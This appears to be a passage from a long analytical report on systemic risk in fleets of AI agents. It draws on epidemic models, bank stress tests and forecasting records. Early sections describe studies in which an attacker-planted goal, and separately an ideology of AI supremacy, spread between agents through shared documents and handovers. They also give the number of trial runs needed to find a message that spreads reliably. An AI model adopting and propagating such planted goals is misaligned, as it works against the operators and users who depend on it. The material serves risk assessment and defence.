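| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

R fell over time because fewer uninfected agents remained, as the standard model predicts. The early figures are rough because each is based on only 19 to 30 infected agents. Kimi's early R is high mainly because one agent infected 19 others. Without that agent, it would be about 1.4.

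The final-size formula, adjusted for three initial infections, predicts that a message with an R0 of 1.59 would infect about 70% of the population. The DeepSeek runs reached at least 90%, probably because the measured R understates R0 in such a small group. If three agents infect the other 27, each of the 30 has infected 0.9 others on average, however contagious the message was. The infected agents also showed no sign of recovering, since whatever they had saved was still in memory 15 steps later.

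The study also measures contact and adoption separately. In the small settings, an agent that read an infected document adopted the goal 69% of the time with Luna and every time with DeepSeek. But only 18–55% of the documents that clean agents read were infected, depending on the model. Infected agents often left the goal out of what they wrote, and the Luna and Kimi agents reproduced it about half as often as the other two. An infected agent may therefore not be very infectious, and a test that stops once the agent has taken in a message won't measure how often it passes the goal on.

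These results come from a deliberate attack in which an outside service controlled by the attacker helped keep the copies intact. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without that service, agents that held the message left it out of 32% of their documents at the first handover and about 65% at the next two. Ordinary mistakes don't have such help, so they may fade sooner. Luna's resistance was also limited. The researchers found a message that spread reliably among Luna agents, though this took 4,002 trial runs, compared with 109 for GPT-OSS-120B.

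### A few agents cause most of the spread

In the larger settings, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Some agents caught the message too late to pass it on, but even among those infected in the first 30 steps, 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

*Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes* describes a framework for such superspreading that Lloyd-Smith and colleagues proposed in 2005. Each infected person has an individual reproduction number, drawn from a distribution whose average is R0. A parameter k measures how uneven the distribution is, and when k is low, a few people cause most infections. For COVID-19, *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites estimates that between 1% and 38% of infected people caused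 80% of further infections.

Uneven transmission makes an outbreak less likely to start. With an R0 of 1.66, the average early value in the document study, a single infection has about a 33% chance of dying out if all agents are equally infectious and transmit at random. With the study's overall k of 0.79, the chance is about 64%. Most introductions then die out, so a company could see several harmless incidents before a serious one. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can occur even when R0 is below 1.

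It also matters why some members spread more than others. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* distinguishes people who have many contacts from people who are biologically more infectious. People with many contacts also tend to catch a disease early, so their influence can fade as an outbreak continues, while more infectious people may keep driving it. In the document study, the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, which suggests that contacts mattered most. An operator could find widely read agents in file-access logs before any outbreak. The pattern didn't hold for every model, as no Luna agent infected more than three others.

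### Populations with more than one model

A single R0 can mislead when agents run on different models. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how ideas spread in teams of six coding agents. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely.

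The usual tool for mixed populations is the next-generation matrix. As *Complex responses to movement-based disease control* explains for trade in livestock, each entry is the expected number of new cases of one type that a single case of another type causes. R0, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which infections multiply per generation once the mix of types has settled.

Suppose half the agents run on model A and half on model B. Agents on model A adopt an error in 40% of contacts, and agents on model B adopt it in 5%. Each infected agent has four contacts before it recovers.

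| | Two contacts with each model | Three contacts with own model, one with the other |
|---|---|---|
| An infected A agent infects | 0.8 A and 0.1 B | 1.2 A and 0.05 B |
| An infected B agent infects | 0.8 A and 0.1 B | 0.4 A and 0.15 B |
| Average of the two totals | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R0 | 0.9 | 1.22 |

The error dies out if the agents mix evenly, but it can grow if they mostly contact agents running the same model, even though the average is the same in both cases. In the second case, about 96% of infections end up among A agents, so the plain average gives far too much weight to B. If a company adds a second, more resistant model but keeps each model in a separate department, the department that kept the first model may gain little protection.

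### When one exposure is not enough

In the standard model, each exposure carries an independent chance of infection. If one contact has a 30% chance of passing on an error, two have a 51% chance. But people adopt some behaviours only after seeing several others do so, a pattern the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy called complex contagion in 2007. Long-distance links speed up the spread of a disease but may do little for complex contagion, because one distant acquaintance supplies only one exposure. Agents that accept a claim only when two sources agree would follow the same pattern, so a single mistaken agent could not start an outbreak among them.

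The evidence so far suggests that one exposure is often enough for AI agents. In the document study, 90% of the agents that caught the message from another agent's document had read no other infected document before. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) tested for complex contagion as alarm spread through a crowd in a simulated evacuation shelter. It replaced I in the infection term with I^h, so that an h above 1 would mean that alarm needs a critical mass. The ordinary model, with h = 1, fitted best, but no single set of rates matched both phases of the outbreak, with or without lasting immunity. Alarm may also be unusually easy to catch from a single neighbour.

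Repeated exposures aren't independent chances either. One Luna agent read six infected document versions and never adopted the goal. If each reading had an independent 69% chance of passing on the goal, an agent would avoid adopting it after six readings only about once in 1,100 cases. Something in that agent's context or task probably made it resistant. Treating exposures as independent can therefore overstate the risk to such an agent, much as treating repeated checks by the same model as independent overstates the protection they give.

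### More links, better answers and more errors

Agents exchange messages because doing so can improve their answers, so an operator can't simply cut the links between them. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates when a network can be both reliable and safe from spreading errors. The paper models 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time on their own. Each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and one answer from every agent it is linked to. An agent needs 16 links to be right at least 90% of the time.

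Links also carry errors. In the example, an infected agent exposes each neighbour to the error 0.12 times on average before it is corrected, so

R = adoption rate × 0.12 × number of links

At an adoption rate of 1/3, R is 0.64 with 16 links and 1.20 with 30 links. Niu and colleagues simulated 500 outbreaks for each combination and counted an outbreak as large if at least seven agents adopted the error.

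| Adoption rate | R with 16 links | R with 30 links | Large outbreaks with 16 links | Large outbreaks with 30 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 4.6% | 19.6% |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.40 | 26.6% | 58.4% |

If agents adopt a third of the errors they meet, networks with 16 to 24 links per agent satisfy both requirements. Above an adoption rate of about 52%, no network does, because the 16 links needed for reliability push R above 1. In a group of 32 agents, however, R = 1 is not a sharp boundary. Nearly 5% of outbreaks became large at an R of 0.64, and most stayed small at an R of 1.20.

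The vote calculation assumes that agents' errors are independent, but Niu and colleagues acknowledge that real agents' errors can be correlated. At the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different model families, the 17 answers in a vote would count as only about 2.3 independent ones. Even a majority vote of three independent agents, each right 65% of the time, is right only 72% of the time. Adding links would then raise the risk of spread without bringing the vote close to 90% reliability.

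The result also depends on whether a sender's existing links weaken when it gains a new one. Niu and colleagues prove that if every sender has a fixed total amount of communication and divides it among its recipients, R equals the adoption rate times that total, however dense the network is. With a total of 1.8 and an adoption rate of 1/3, R is 0.6 whether an agent has 16 links or 30. Density can still affect how often outbreaks become large. With an adoption rate of 2/3, R was 1.2 at every density, but the share that became large ranged from 16% to 28%.

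The right version depends on what the agents send. If an agent can copy an instruction to 30 others as easily as to 16, the number of messages it sends isn't fixed, so each new link adds risk. An agent with ten tasks to hand out makes ten handovers, however many agents it could choose from. A company could therefore worry less about how many agents can receive tasks from a planner than about how many read the planner's announcements.

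Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of grok-4.3. They planted a false answer in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it in 36 tasks. The average rose from 0.67 neighbours with two links per agent to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. A third of the exposed neighbours accepted the answer at each number of links, so the average rose only because more agents were exposed. In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents with two links and 33% with four or five.

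The experiment's design determined that third. Each agent saw one reliability figure for its own source and another for its neighbour's report, and accepted the report only when the report's figure was higher, which was true for two of the six figures. The model followed this rule in all 420 decisions. Niu and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following. It confirms that the equations describe agents that follow the rule, but it doesn't show how often agents without the rule would believe a false report.

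### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

A message changes as agents rephrase it, and the changes depend on its meaning. Papadopoulos and colleagues sent ideologies through chains of up to ten handovers, in which each agent met the next one briefly. Every agent's context was wiped between sessions, so only files carried the ideology forward. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a message about depending on the Linux system that the agents ran on. In another, a demand for AI rights was reduced to a custom of treating the next agent as real. Some ideologies survived largely intact. Where the content drifted, the message kept spreading just as well.

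Messages change as they spread, as viruses do, but an agent rewrites a message in words that make sense to it, and these may also appeal to similar agents. R0 can be calculated from every agent that passes something on, or only from those that hold the original idea. The first measure may stay high after the harmful content has gone, while the second can fall below 1 as a different idea continues to spread. An assessor has to choose a definition before counting infections. With either definition, a filter that searches for the original wording may miss later versions.

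Documents can also remain infectious long after their authors have stopped working on them. In one DeepSeek run, a document infected 14 agents directly over 41 steps. Those infections and the later ones they led to made up 22 of the run's 30. In a run with another model, one chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed when agents read documents still in circulation. Resetting every agent would not have ended either outbreak, because agents could catch the message again from the documents.

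Spread through documents is closer to cholera than to influenza. John Snow traced cases of cholera in London to a water pump on Broad Street, where people could catch the disease without meeting anyone who had it. Epidemiologists can model contaminated water as a separate source of infection, and the same approach could work for documents. The duration in R0 would then have to include how long people and agents keep using a file, which could be years for a template or a set of standing instructions.

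A supplier can change every copy of a hosted model at once, which is the difference that most favours AI. Health authorities have to vaccinate people one at a time, and for a disease with an R0 of 2 they need to make at least half the population immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave near-total immunity to the ideas they tested. An operator could add such a warning to a thousand agents in minutes, so a monoculture can make a message easier to stop as well as easier to spread.

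The advantage has limits even if attackers and agents don't change their behaviour during the outbreak. A supplier can't update copies of an open-weight model that other companies run themselves. An update also leaves infected documents and memories in place, so any agent that misses the update can be reinfected by them. And a system that delivers a correction to every agent within minutes can deliver a faulty one just as quickly, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers.

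## Designing a stress test for a whole system of AI agents

Clearing and epidemic models predict how failure spreads if banks or agents follow fixed rules. In a stress test, supervisors can also ask the members of a system what they would do. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, divide any such test into four parts: the exposures under stress, a scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a measure of the outcome. For a bank, these might be its loans, a deep recession, equations that link unemployment to defaults, and the capital left at the end.

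### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, when investors could not tell how much more American banks would lose, US regulators began to test all 19 American-owned banking groups with assets above $100 billion, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, described the procedure in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*.

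Each bank estimated its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 in two scenarios. One followed the consensus forecast, and the other had a deeper recession and a larger fall in house prices. To make the estimates comparable, supervisors gave every bank the same ranges of loss rates. For the worse scenario, the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) lists 3–4% for the safest mortgages, 21–28% for subprime mortgages and 18–20% for credit cards. A bank could use a different rate if it had supporting evidence. More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks challenging and adjusting the banks' figures and checking them against the supervisors' own models.

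To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, and a broader measure of capital of at least 6%, even in the worse scenario. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and common equity of 50. If it would lose 60 and earn 35 in that scenario, it would end with common equity of 25. It needs 40 to meet the 4% requirement, so it has to raise 15 now.

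Supervisors estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the worse scenario. The projected loss rate on loans, 9.1% over two years, was higher than in any two-year period since 1920, including the Depression. Ten banks fell short of the capital they needed, by $185 billion in total. They had already covered about $110 billion of that through sales, new capital and better earnings, which left $75 billion to raise. The regulators published the results for each bank, although they normally keep examinations confidential.

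Publishing bad news about a bank can start a run on it, so a supervisor with no remedy to offer has a reason to test leniently. The US Treasury removed much of that reason by committing to provide temporary capital to banks that couldn't yet raise it from investors. The banks had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. By November, the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve (2009), which credited the test with helping to restore confidence. The test's contribution is hard to isolate because the government was also guaranteeing bank debts and had already put capital into many banks.

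Supervisors examined the 19 banks at the same time, but the scenario did not change in response to the banks' actions. If five of them had planned to survive by selling the same bonds, each plan could have looked sound on its own.

### Letting firms react to each other

The Bank of England designed its system-wide exploratory scenario to find such clashes. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses (Bank of England, 2024). In the scenario, a geopolitical shock raised yields on gilts (British government bonds) by 1.15 percentage points over ten working days, corporate borrowing costs jumped, and a hedge fund defaulted.

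The first round began in November 2023, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. Investment firms worked out day by day how the shock would affect them and how they would respond, and banks reported how they would treat those firms. The Bank added up the answers and compared what each firm expected of the others. In the second round, it told firms where their expectations clashed. It also worsened the scenario to reflect their combined actions, with a larger rise in corporate borrowing costs and less credit available. It then asked firms what they would change.

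The clearest clash was over repo, which is short-term borrowing against bonds. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo to meet at least some urgent needs. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Banks would have renewed existing repo for almost all their clients but increased it for fewer than 20%. The banks had the money to lend more but worried about which client might default next. The clash appeared only because funds and banks answered questions about the same two weeks. If they had tested themselves separately, a fund could have passed by assuming it would get new repo and a bank by refusing to provide it.

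Another problem began when funds that pension schemes use to hedge their liabilities asked the schemes for £16.5 billion to restore their safety margins. To raise it, many schemes sold bonds or withdrew money from bond funds, which then had to sell bonds too. Across all sectors, firms wanted to sell roughly £7.5 billion of high-grade sterling corporate bonds, but banks were willing to take on only about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Other buyers would have arrived too slowly, so the Bank concluded that prices would have to fall quickly before sellers could find buyers.

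More reassuringly, gilts kept trading, and the Bank found no evidence that falling corporate bond prices would cause another large wave of sales. But gilt sales reached 70% of the amount banks would buy before asking for better terms, and selling another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have reached the limit.

The results also went out of date quickly. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market at the start of the exercise and large net borrowers a year later. The Bank estimated that if banks cut repo lending to hedge funds by 10% in a similar shock, the funds might sell up to £5 billion of gilts, more than all the investment firms had sold in the original exercise. Results for AI agents could go out of date even faster, because a provider can replace the agents' underlying model overnight. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*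 that agents that keep learning complicate the usual ways of validating financial models.

### Working back from the failure

A reverse stress test starts with the damage and searches for whatever could cause it, whereas both earlier exercises started with a scenario and estimated the damage. For the company whose ten payment agents all run on model B, the assessor could define failure as a day on which no supplier gets paid. The assessor lists everything that could stop the payments, such as an outage of model B, a corrupted file of bank details or an expired password for the payment system, then crosses out whatever the company's backups would handle. The remaining causes are often combinations, such as an outage of model B in the same week that the only two people who can make payments by hand are on holiday.

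A reverse test avoids an argument about how severe the scenario should be, and it needs little historical data. Borio and colleagues mention a proposal to use reverse tests in countries with poor financial data for that reason, and data on AI failures are poorer still. However, a reverse test gives no probability. Someone still has to decide which routes to failure are plausible, and Borio and colleagues observe that people usually base that judgment on past events.

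An assessor would do better to rank attack routes by the effort each would take, because an attacker, like the assessor, starts from the damage and works back to the easiest way of causing it.

### Banks that passed and then needed rescue

European supervisors stress-tested their banks in 2010 and published the results. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) recounts that two Irish banks passed but later needed large amounts of capital, most of it from the Irish government. No government defaulted in the scenario, although investors already feared that some would. Banks had to recognise losses on government bonds they held for trading, but not on their much larger holdings outside their trading books. National supervisors also defined the pass mark inconsistently.

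The 2011 test was tougher. Supervisors also assumed losses on those other government bonds and higher borrowing costs for banks, and they applied a single pass mark of core capital equal to 5% of risk-weighted assets. In July, the European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011) put the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia at 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark. In October, Dexia agreed to sell its Belgian bank to the Belgian state for €4 billion during what The Independent described as a severe liquidity squeeze. The European Commission temporarily approved the sale to preserve financial stability.

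Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported that a Commission spokesperson defended the test by saying government debt markets had deteriorated since July. This is a weak defence, since a stress test is meant to account for deteriorating markets. A better explanation is that the test measured capital, while Dexia ran short of funding. An AI provider could likewise pass a test of spare computing capacity and still fail because nobody can reverse a bad update.

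On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. Its largest banks collapsed within two months. Borio and colleagues, who open with this example, knew of no system-wide stress test before the 2008 crisis that had identified the growing danger. They think such tests are poor at giving warning in calm times but can be quite effective in managing a crisis that has already begun.

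Part of the trouble is that most models assume a shock twice as large does about twice the damage, and leave out how banks' reactions make things worse. Such a model produces a disaster only after an enormous shock, but a fragile system can break down after an ordinary one. Banks also look strongest in a boom, when profits are high and few borrowers default. People also dismiss scenarios that turn out to matter. Before the crisis, the gap between two closely watched interbank interest rates was usually 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. Few people would have taken seriously a test in which it rose above 3 points, as it later did.

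Alfaro and Drehmann, in *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009), checked how often a severe-looking scenario would have been severe enough. For 43 banking crises in 30 countries, they built a simple model of economic growth from the data available beforehand and applied the worst forecasting error the model had ever made. Actual growth fell further than simulated growth in 67% of cases, including all 11 crises that began in 2007 or 2008. The simulated stress was severe enough in 64% of cases when growth had already been weak for three years, compared with 17% after strong growth. Supervisors use richer models, but the difference between weak and strong times fits what Borio and colleagues, who include Drehmann, argue.

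American regulators therefore had an advantage in 2009, because everybody already knew that mortgages were the problem and that a deep recession was possible, and banks' accounts already looked bad.

For AI agents, the calm-times problem is probably worse. Each month without a serious outage makes one seem less likely and encourages companies to delegate more. There is also no past crisis to use as a worst case. But a company can test its agents directly by disconnecting them from their model on a Sunday morning, whereas a central bank can't arrange a recession to see how banks cope. The results may mislead if agents behave differently when they recognise a drill, and a drill at one company tests only that company's plan.

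### The steps for AI agents

The organizer of a system-wide test would start from the dependency map and invite the parties at both ends of every important link. These are the model and cloud providers, the companies whose agents do urgent work, the owners of data that many agents read, and anyone named in a backup plan. If only customers took part, each could assume it would get spare capacity that no provider has, much as the funds assumed they could get repo financing. The Bank of England's sample leaned towards large firms, but an AI test should include some small ones because they are less likely to have staff who can take over from the agents.

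The organiser then writes the scenarios. Three would cover quite different kinds of failure.

| Scenario | What happens | What the organiser needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | From 9:00, agents misread some dates, and nobody notices until 15:00 | Who can return to the old version, and who can find and redo the day's wrong work |
| Provider outage | A provider stops at 9:00 and can't estimate when it will be back | Where its customers send their work, and how soon |
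| Corrupted shared data source | For three days, a widely used company register contains altered bank details | Who can tell which payments relied on it |

A second model provider is a good backup in the outage. In the faulty update, it helps only after somebody notices the errors, and by then six hours of wrong work may have reached other agents. It doesn't help with the corrupted register, because a different model would read the same false details. A company that tested only the outage could therefore think it is much safer than it is. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, suggests a variant in which a provider works perfectly but a policy decision cuts off its customers in several countries.

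Participants need common assumptions, as the banks did in 2009. The organiser might specify that 3% of the agents' outputs are wrong during the faulty update, unless a company has evidence for another figure. Without common assumptions, an optimistic company will look safer than a careful one.

Each participant then records what it would do, when, and what it expects from the others. Daily answers were enough for pension funds, but software can send work to another provider within seconds, before any manager has read the alert, so an AI test needs a timeline in minutes. Managers may also not know how their agents would respond. Where possible, the company should run the agents through the scenario in a copy of their working environment rather than rely on managers' predictions.

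The organiser adds up the answers, checks each expectation against the other party's reply, and sends the combined result back for a second round. Two rounds may not be enough. In Eisenberg and Noe's clearing model, payments always settle at a consistent set of values, but there is no such proof for people and agents who are changing their plans. Some may rush when they hear of a shortage and hold back when they hear that others are rushing. If the answers keep changing between rounds, the organiser should report their range instead of only the last round's answers.

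Pass criteria should describe what users of the system need, for example that 95% of urgent payments arrive on the same day. The organiser has to set the criteria before seeing any answers, or it will face pressure to choose a level that everybody meets. The Bank of England set no pass mark for individual firms because it wanted to learn how they interact. A first AI test could also set no pass mark for individual companies, but still set a criterion for the whole system.

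An equivalent of the Treasury's promise is harder to find. A government can supply capital quickly, but not trained invoice clerks or a data centre, so any backstop has to exist before the test. Publication also carries a risk that it didn't carry in 2009, because a detailed account of which provider fails, and how, would help an attacker. The organiser could publish the system-wide result and give each participant its own details privately.

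### Sixty good plans that fail together

Suppose providers A, B and C carry 60, 25 and 15 units of work. B and C can each run 40% above normal, so B has room for 10 more units and C for 6. Sixty firms each send one unit to A, and each has a plan to move it to B or C if A fails. A supervisor who tests these firms one at a time finds that all sixty plans work, because B and C can each take one more unit.

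Now A fails and half its users switch, sending 30 units of work to B and C, which have room for only 16. B and C together now receive 70 units and can handle 56. If they treat all requests alike and the load divides in proportion to their capacity, everyone gets 80% of their work done. The original customers of B and C lose 8 units, although they had nothing to do with A. If B and C serve those customers first, 14 of the 30 firms that switched have no backup.

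In the second round, the organiser tells all sixty firms about the shortage. The news could make things better or worse.

| Reaction | Units that switch | Units that fit | Units left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change: half the firms switch | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Firms hurry to switch before the others: three-quarters do | 45 | 16 | 29 |
| More firms wait or use staff: a quarter switch | 15 | 16 | 0 |

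Each firm has reason to hurry, as does a depositor who hears that a bank is short of cash. Agents could add to the pressure by resending every refused request, which increases traffic without completing more work. The first-round answers don't show which of these reactions to expect, so the second round is worth the effort.

A reverse test of the same system finds what would overload B and C. If A stops completely, they overload once more than 16 of its 60 units of work (27%) move to them. If half of any interrupted work moves, they overload once A loses more than 53% of its capacity. A partial outage, which many firms might not think worth planning for, would be enough to overload them.

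Whether the system passes also depends on the criterion. Suppose a fifth of the work at each provider is urgent, or 20 units in all. B and C could do all of it, because they have room for 16 more units and A's users have only 12 urgent ones. But if half of A's urgent work switches and B and C treat all requests alike, only about 11 of the 20 units get done. The system would then fail a criterion based on urgent work despite having enough capacity to meet it, because non-urgent work would use some of that capacity. The example also optimistically assumes that work can switch providers without losing quality. Agents set up for A's model may make more mistakes on B's, which a count of units doesn't capture.

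### How far authorities had got by late 2026

Financial authorities' first concern was cyberattacks. In July, the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) discussed common exposures and included an illustrative hypothetical scenario. The following month, Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that the most advanced AI models may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial system* that Bailey urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". This is the right kind of scenario, but firms that prepare for it separately could end up with sixty good plans of the sort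 described above.

In November, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described how AI agents could speed up a bank run without any attack. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026), he warned that agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to respond. A bank that bases its stress test on past runs assumes that people need time to hear the news and act. If agents with similar triggers managed a quarter of its deposits, those deposits could all leave within the same hour.

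Barr also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation. This complicates the choice of participants, because a bank that can't identify agents can't easily say how many of them manage its deposits. Barr was less worried about trading at present, because generative AI was not yet widely used to trade autonomously, although a small group of similar models could make traders react alike.

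Academic work offers a way to put rough numbers on that trading scenario. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (not the report of the same name by Cecchetti and colleagues), published a model in April in which AI traders amplify extreme losses by a factor of

1 / (1 − r), with r = φ × ρ × β / λ

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly their predictions affect what they predict, and λ is how far a trade moves the price. Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28 from American investment managers' quarterly filings. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18–54% larger.

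A supervisor could use the formula for a simple macroprudential test of what would happen if the traders became more alike. If ρ rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and nothing else changed, extreme losses would be 29–111% larger than without the amplification. However, the inputs are uncertain. Meng and Chen infer AI use partly from how similar managers' holdings have become, and holdings can converge for other reasons. They also acknowledge that they haven't established β causally. The calculation also lacks the main advance of the 2024 exercise, which was to let participants see the results and change their plans.

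The Bank of England may eventually try the fuller version. Turmoil caused by AI was among the options for its next system-wide exercise, according to *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal in October. The Bank had not made a decision. Its current exercise, on private markets, is due to finish in 2027 and already includes a fall in AI companies' valuations and a setback to AI development. That tests what happens to investors when AI falls short of expectations, but it doesn't test whether a firm can pay its suppliers when its agents stop. For the provider example, the Bank would also have to include the companies that run the models, which were not among the sectors it listed in 2024.

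## Calibrating and checking the models when data are scarce

Most numbers in the AI models described so far come from small experiments or from assumptions. To apply those models to a real fleet, an assessor needs at least four estimates: how often agents fail, how often an agent adopts an error that reaches it, how many other agents it contacts, and how long it takes to recover.

| Quantity | Most useful source | How the source can mislead |
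|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Logs of finished tasks, with a sample checked by hand | Errors that nobody noticed are missing |
| Adoption rate | Experiments that plant an error | A planted error may be more convincing than a real one |
| Contact rate | Message and file-access logs | An agent may open a file without relying on it |
| Time to recovery | Session logs and incident records | Cases that are still open drop out of the average |

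Because R is a product of several estimates, modest uncertainty in each can leave R very uncertain. In the earlier example of an agent with a wrong exchange rate, R was 1.5. Suppose the company knows only that the agent contacts two to four others a day, that 15–35% of them adopt the error, and that correction takes one to three days. R could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.2, so the error might die out or reach nearly every agent. R reaches those extremes only if all three estimates are off in the same direction, but varying the correction time alone gives values from 0.75 to 2.25. The company should probably measure correction time first.

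### What each source can supply

Experiments work well for measuring adoption rates because the experimenter controls what reaches the agent. They are less useful for ruling out rare failures. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

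Deployment logs are much larger, but their size overstates how much evidence they contain about shared faults. A thousand agents on one model produce a thousand records a day, but a fault in the model affects all of them, so each day is closer to one observation than to a thousand. In the example from Nagaraj and Lee, a shared shock occurs in 3% of periods. If a period is a month, a two-year log has a 48% chance of containing no shock, however many agents it covers.

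Incident reports add cases from outside the company, but their contents depend on the reporting rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as well as events that did. A scheme that left out these near misses would record fewer incidents for the same agents.

When there are no data, an assessor can ask experts, preferably after testing them. In Cooke's classical model, experts give ranges for quantities whose true values the assessor already knows. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow then get more weight on the open questions. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) used the same method to score 22 forecasting models rather than people. In an assessment of AI agents, the test questions might include how long each of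 last year's ten largest provider outages lasted.

### How well the original models forecast

Economists have tested their measures of systemic risk against several decades of data. Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2016), in *Systemic risk and the macroeconomy*, studied how changes in 19 such measures affected later shocks to industrial production and other economic quantities in the US and Europe. They looked at the whole distribution of shocks because a rise in systemic risk can make a severe downturn more likely without changing the most likely outcome. They also combined the measures into indexes, which predicted later shocks in periods not used to build them.

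That is a real but limited success. If an index correctly shows that the chance of a severe downturn has risen from 5% to 15%, there will still usually be no downturn. The index also doesn't identify which bank will fail. AI researchers have no equivalent of decades of production figures to test an index against.

Epidemic forecasts have a more detailed record. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models that forecast weekly deaths in the United States between April 2020 and October 2021. One was a naive baseline whose central forecast was that deaths would stay at the previous week's number. Eighteen models had less error than the baseline, and nine did no better.

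Errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The two teams that forecast twenty weeks ahead for every state had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large at that horizon as at one week, mainly because their models assigned too little probability to rising deaths. Even so, 19 models beat the baseline at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. Last week's number predicts next month much less well than next week, so a model's advantage over that naive guess can grow even as its own errors do.

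The models were also inaccurate around turning points. They generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. Many were overconfident. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but three models' ranges did so only about a third of the time.

The best performer was an ensemble that combined all eligible forecasts each week and had 39% less error than the baseline. It made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. Combining forecasts, like averaging AI agents' answers, can't remove a mistake that all the models share, and the ensemble was late at turning points too. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

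An assessor of AI agents would therefore gain little from running one epidemic model with five sets of parameter values. It would be more useful to combine a model with only shared faults, one in which agents mix at random, and one that follows the actual message links. The assessor should report how far the models' results differ as well as their average, since the results might be similar for next week but completely different on whether a second model provider would help. The COVID-19 record also gives little support to year-long projections of how a harmful message would spread among agents, since forecasters with weekly death counts from every state had trouble beyond a month.

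### Incident counts are not rates

Public databases of AI incidents look like a ready source of failure rates, but the number of reports depends on at least three things:

reports = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose agents complete 10 million tasks in one year and cause 10 harmful errors per million, of which the press reports 5%. The database gets 5 reports. The next year, agents complete 40 million tasks and cause only 5 errors per million, but AI is now a bigger story and the press reports 20%. The database gets 40 reports. Reports have risen eightfold although the error rate per task has halved.

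*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the trends in harm and in use separately before labelling a type of incident. One of its five labels is "Unclassifiable", for cases where the data don't support an answer. This label is useful because a monitoring system without it would sometimes have to give an answer that the data don't support.

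Reporting delays also make recent months look safer than they were, because some of their incidents haven't reached the database yet. Epidemiologists correct for this by *nowcasting*, which uses past delays to estimate how many cases haven't been reported yet. If 40% of incidents are usually reported within a month and the database has 6 for last month, the estimated total is 15. The correction becomes very uncertain when the numbers are small or the delays change.

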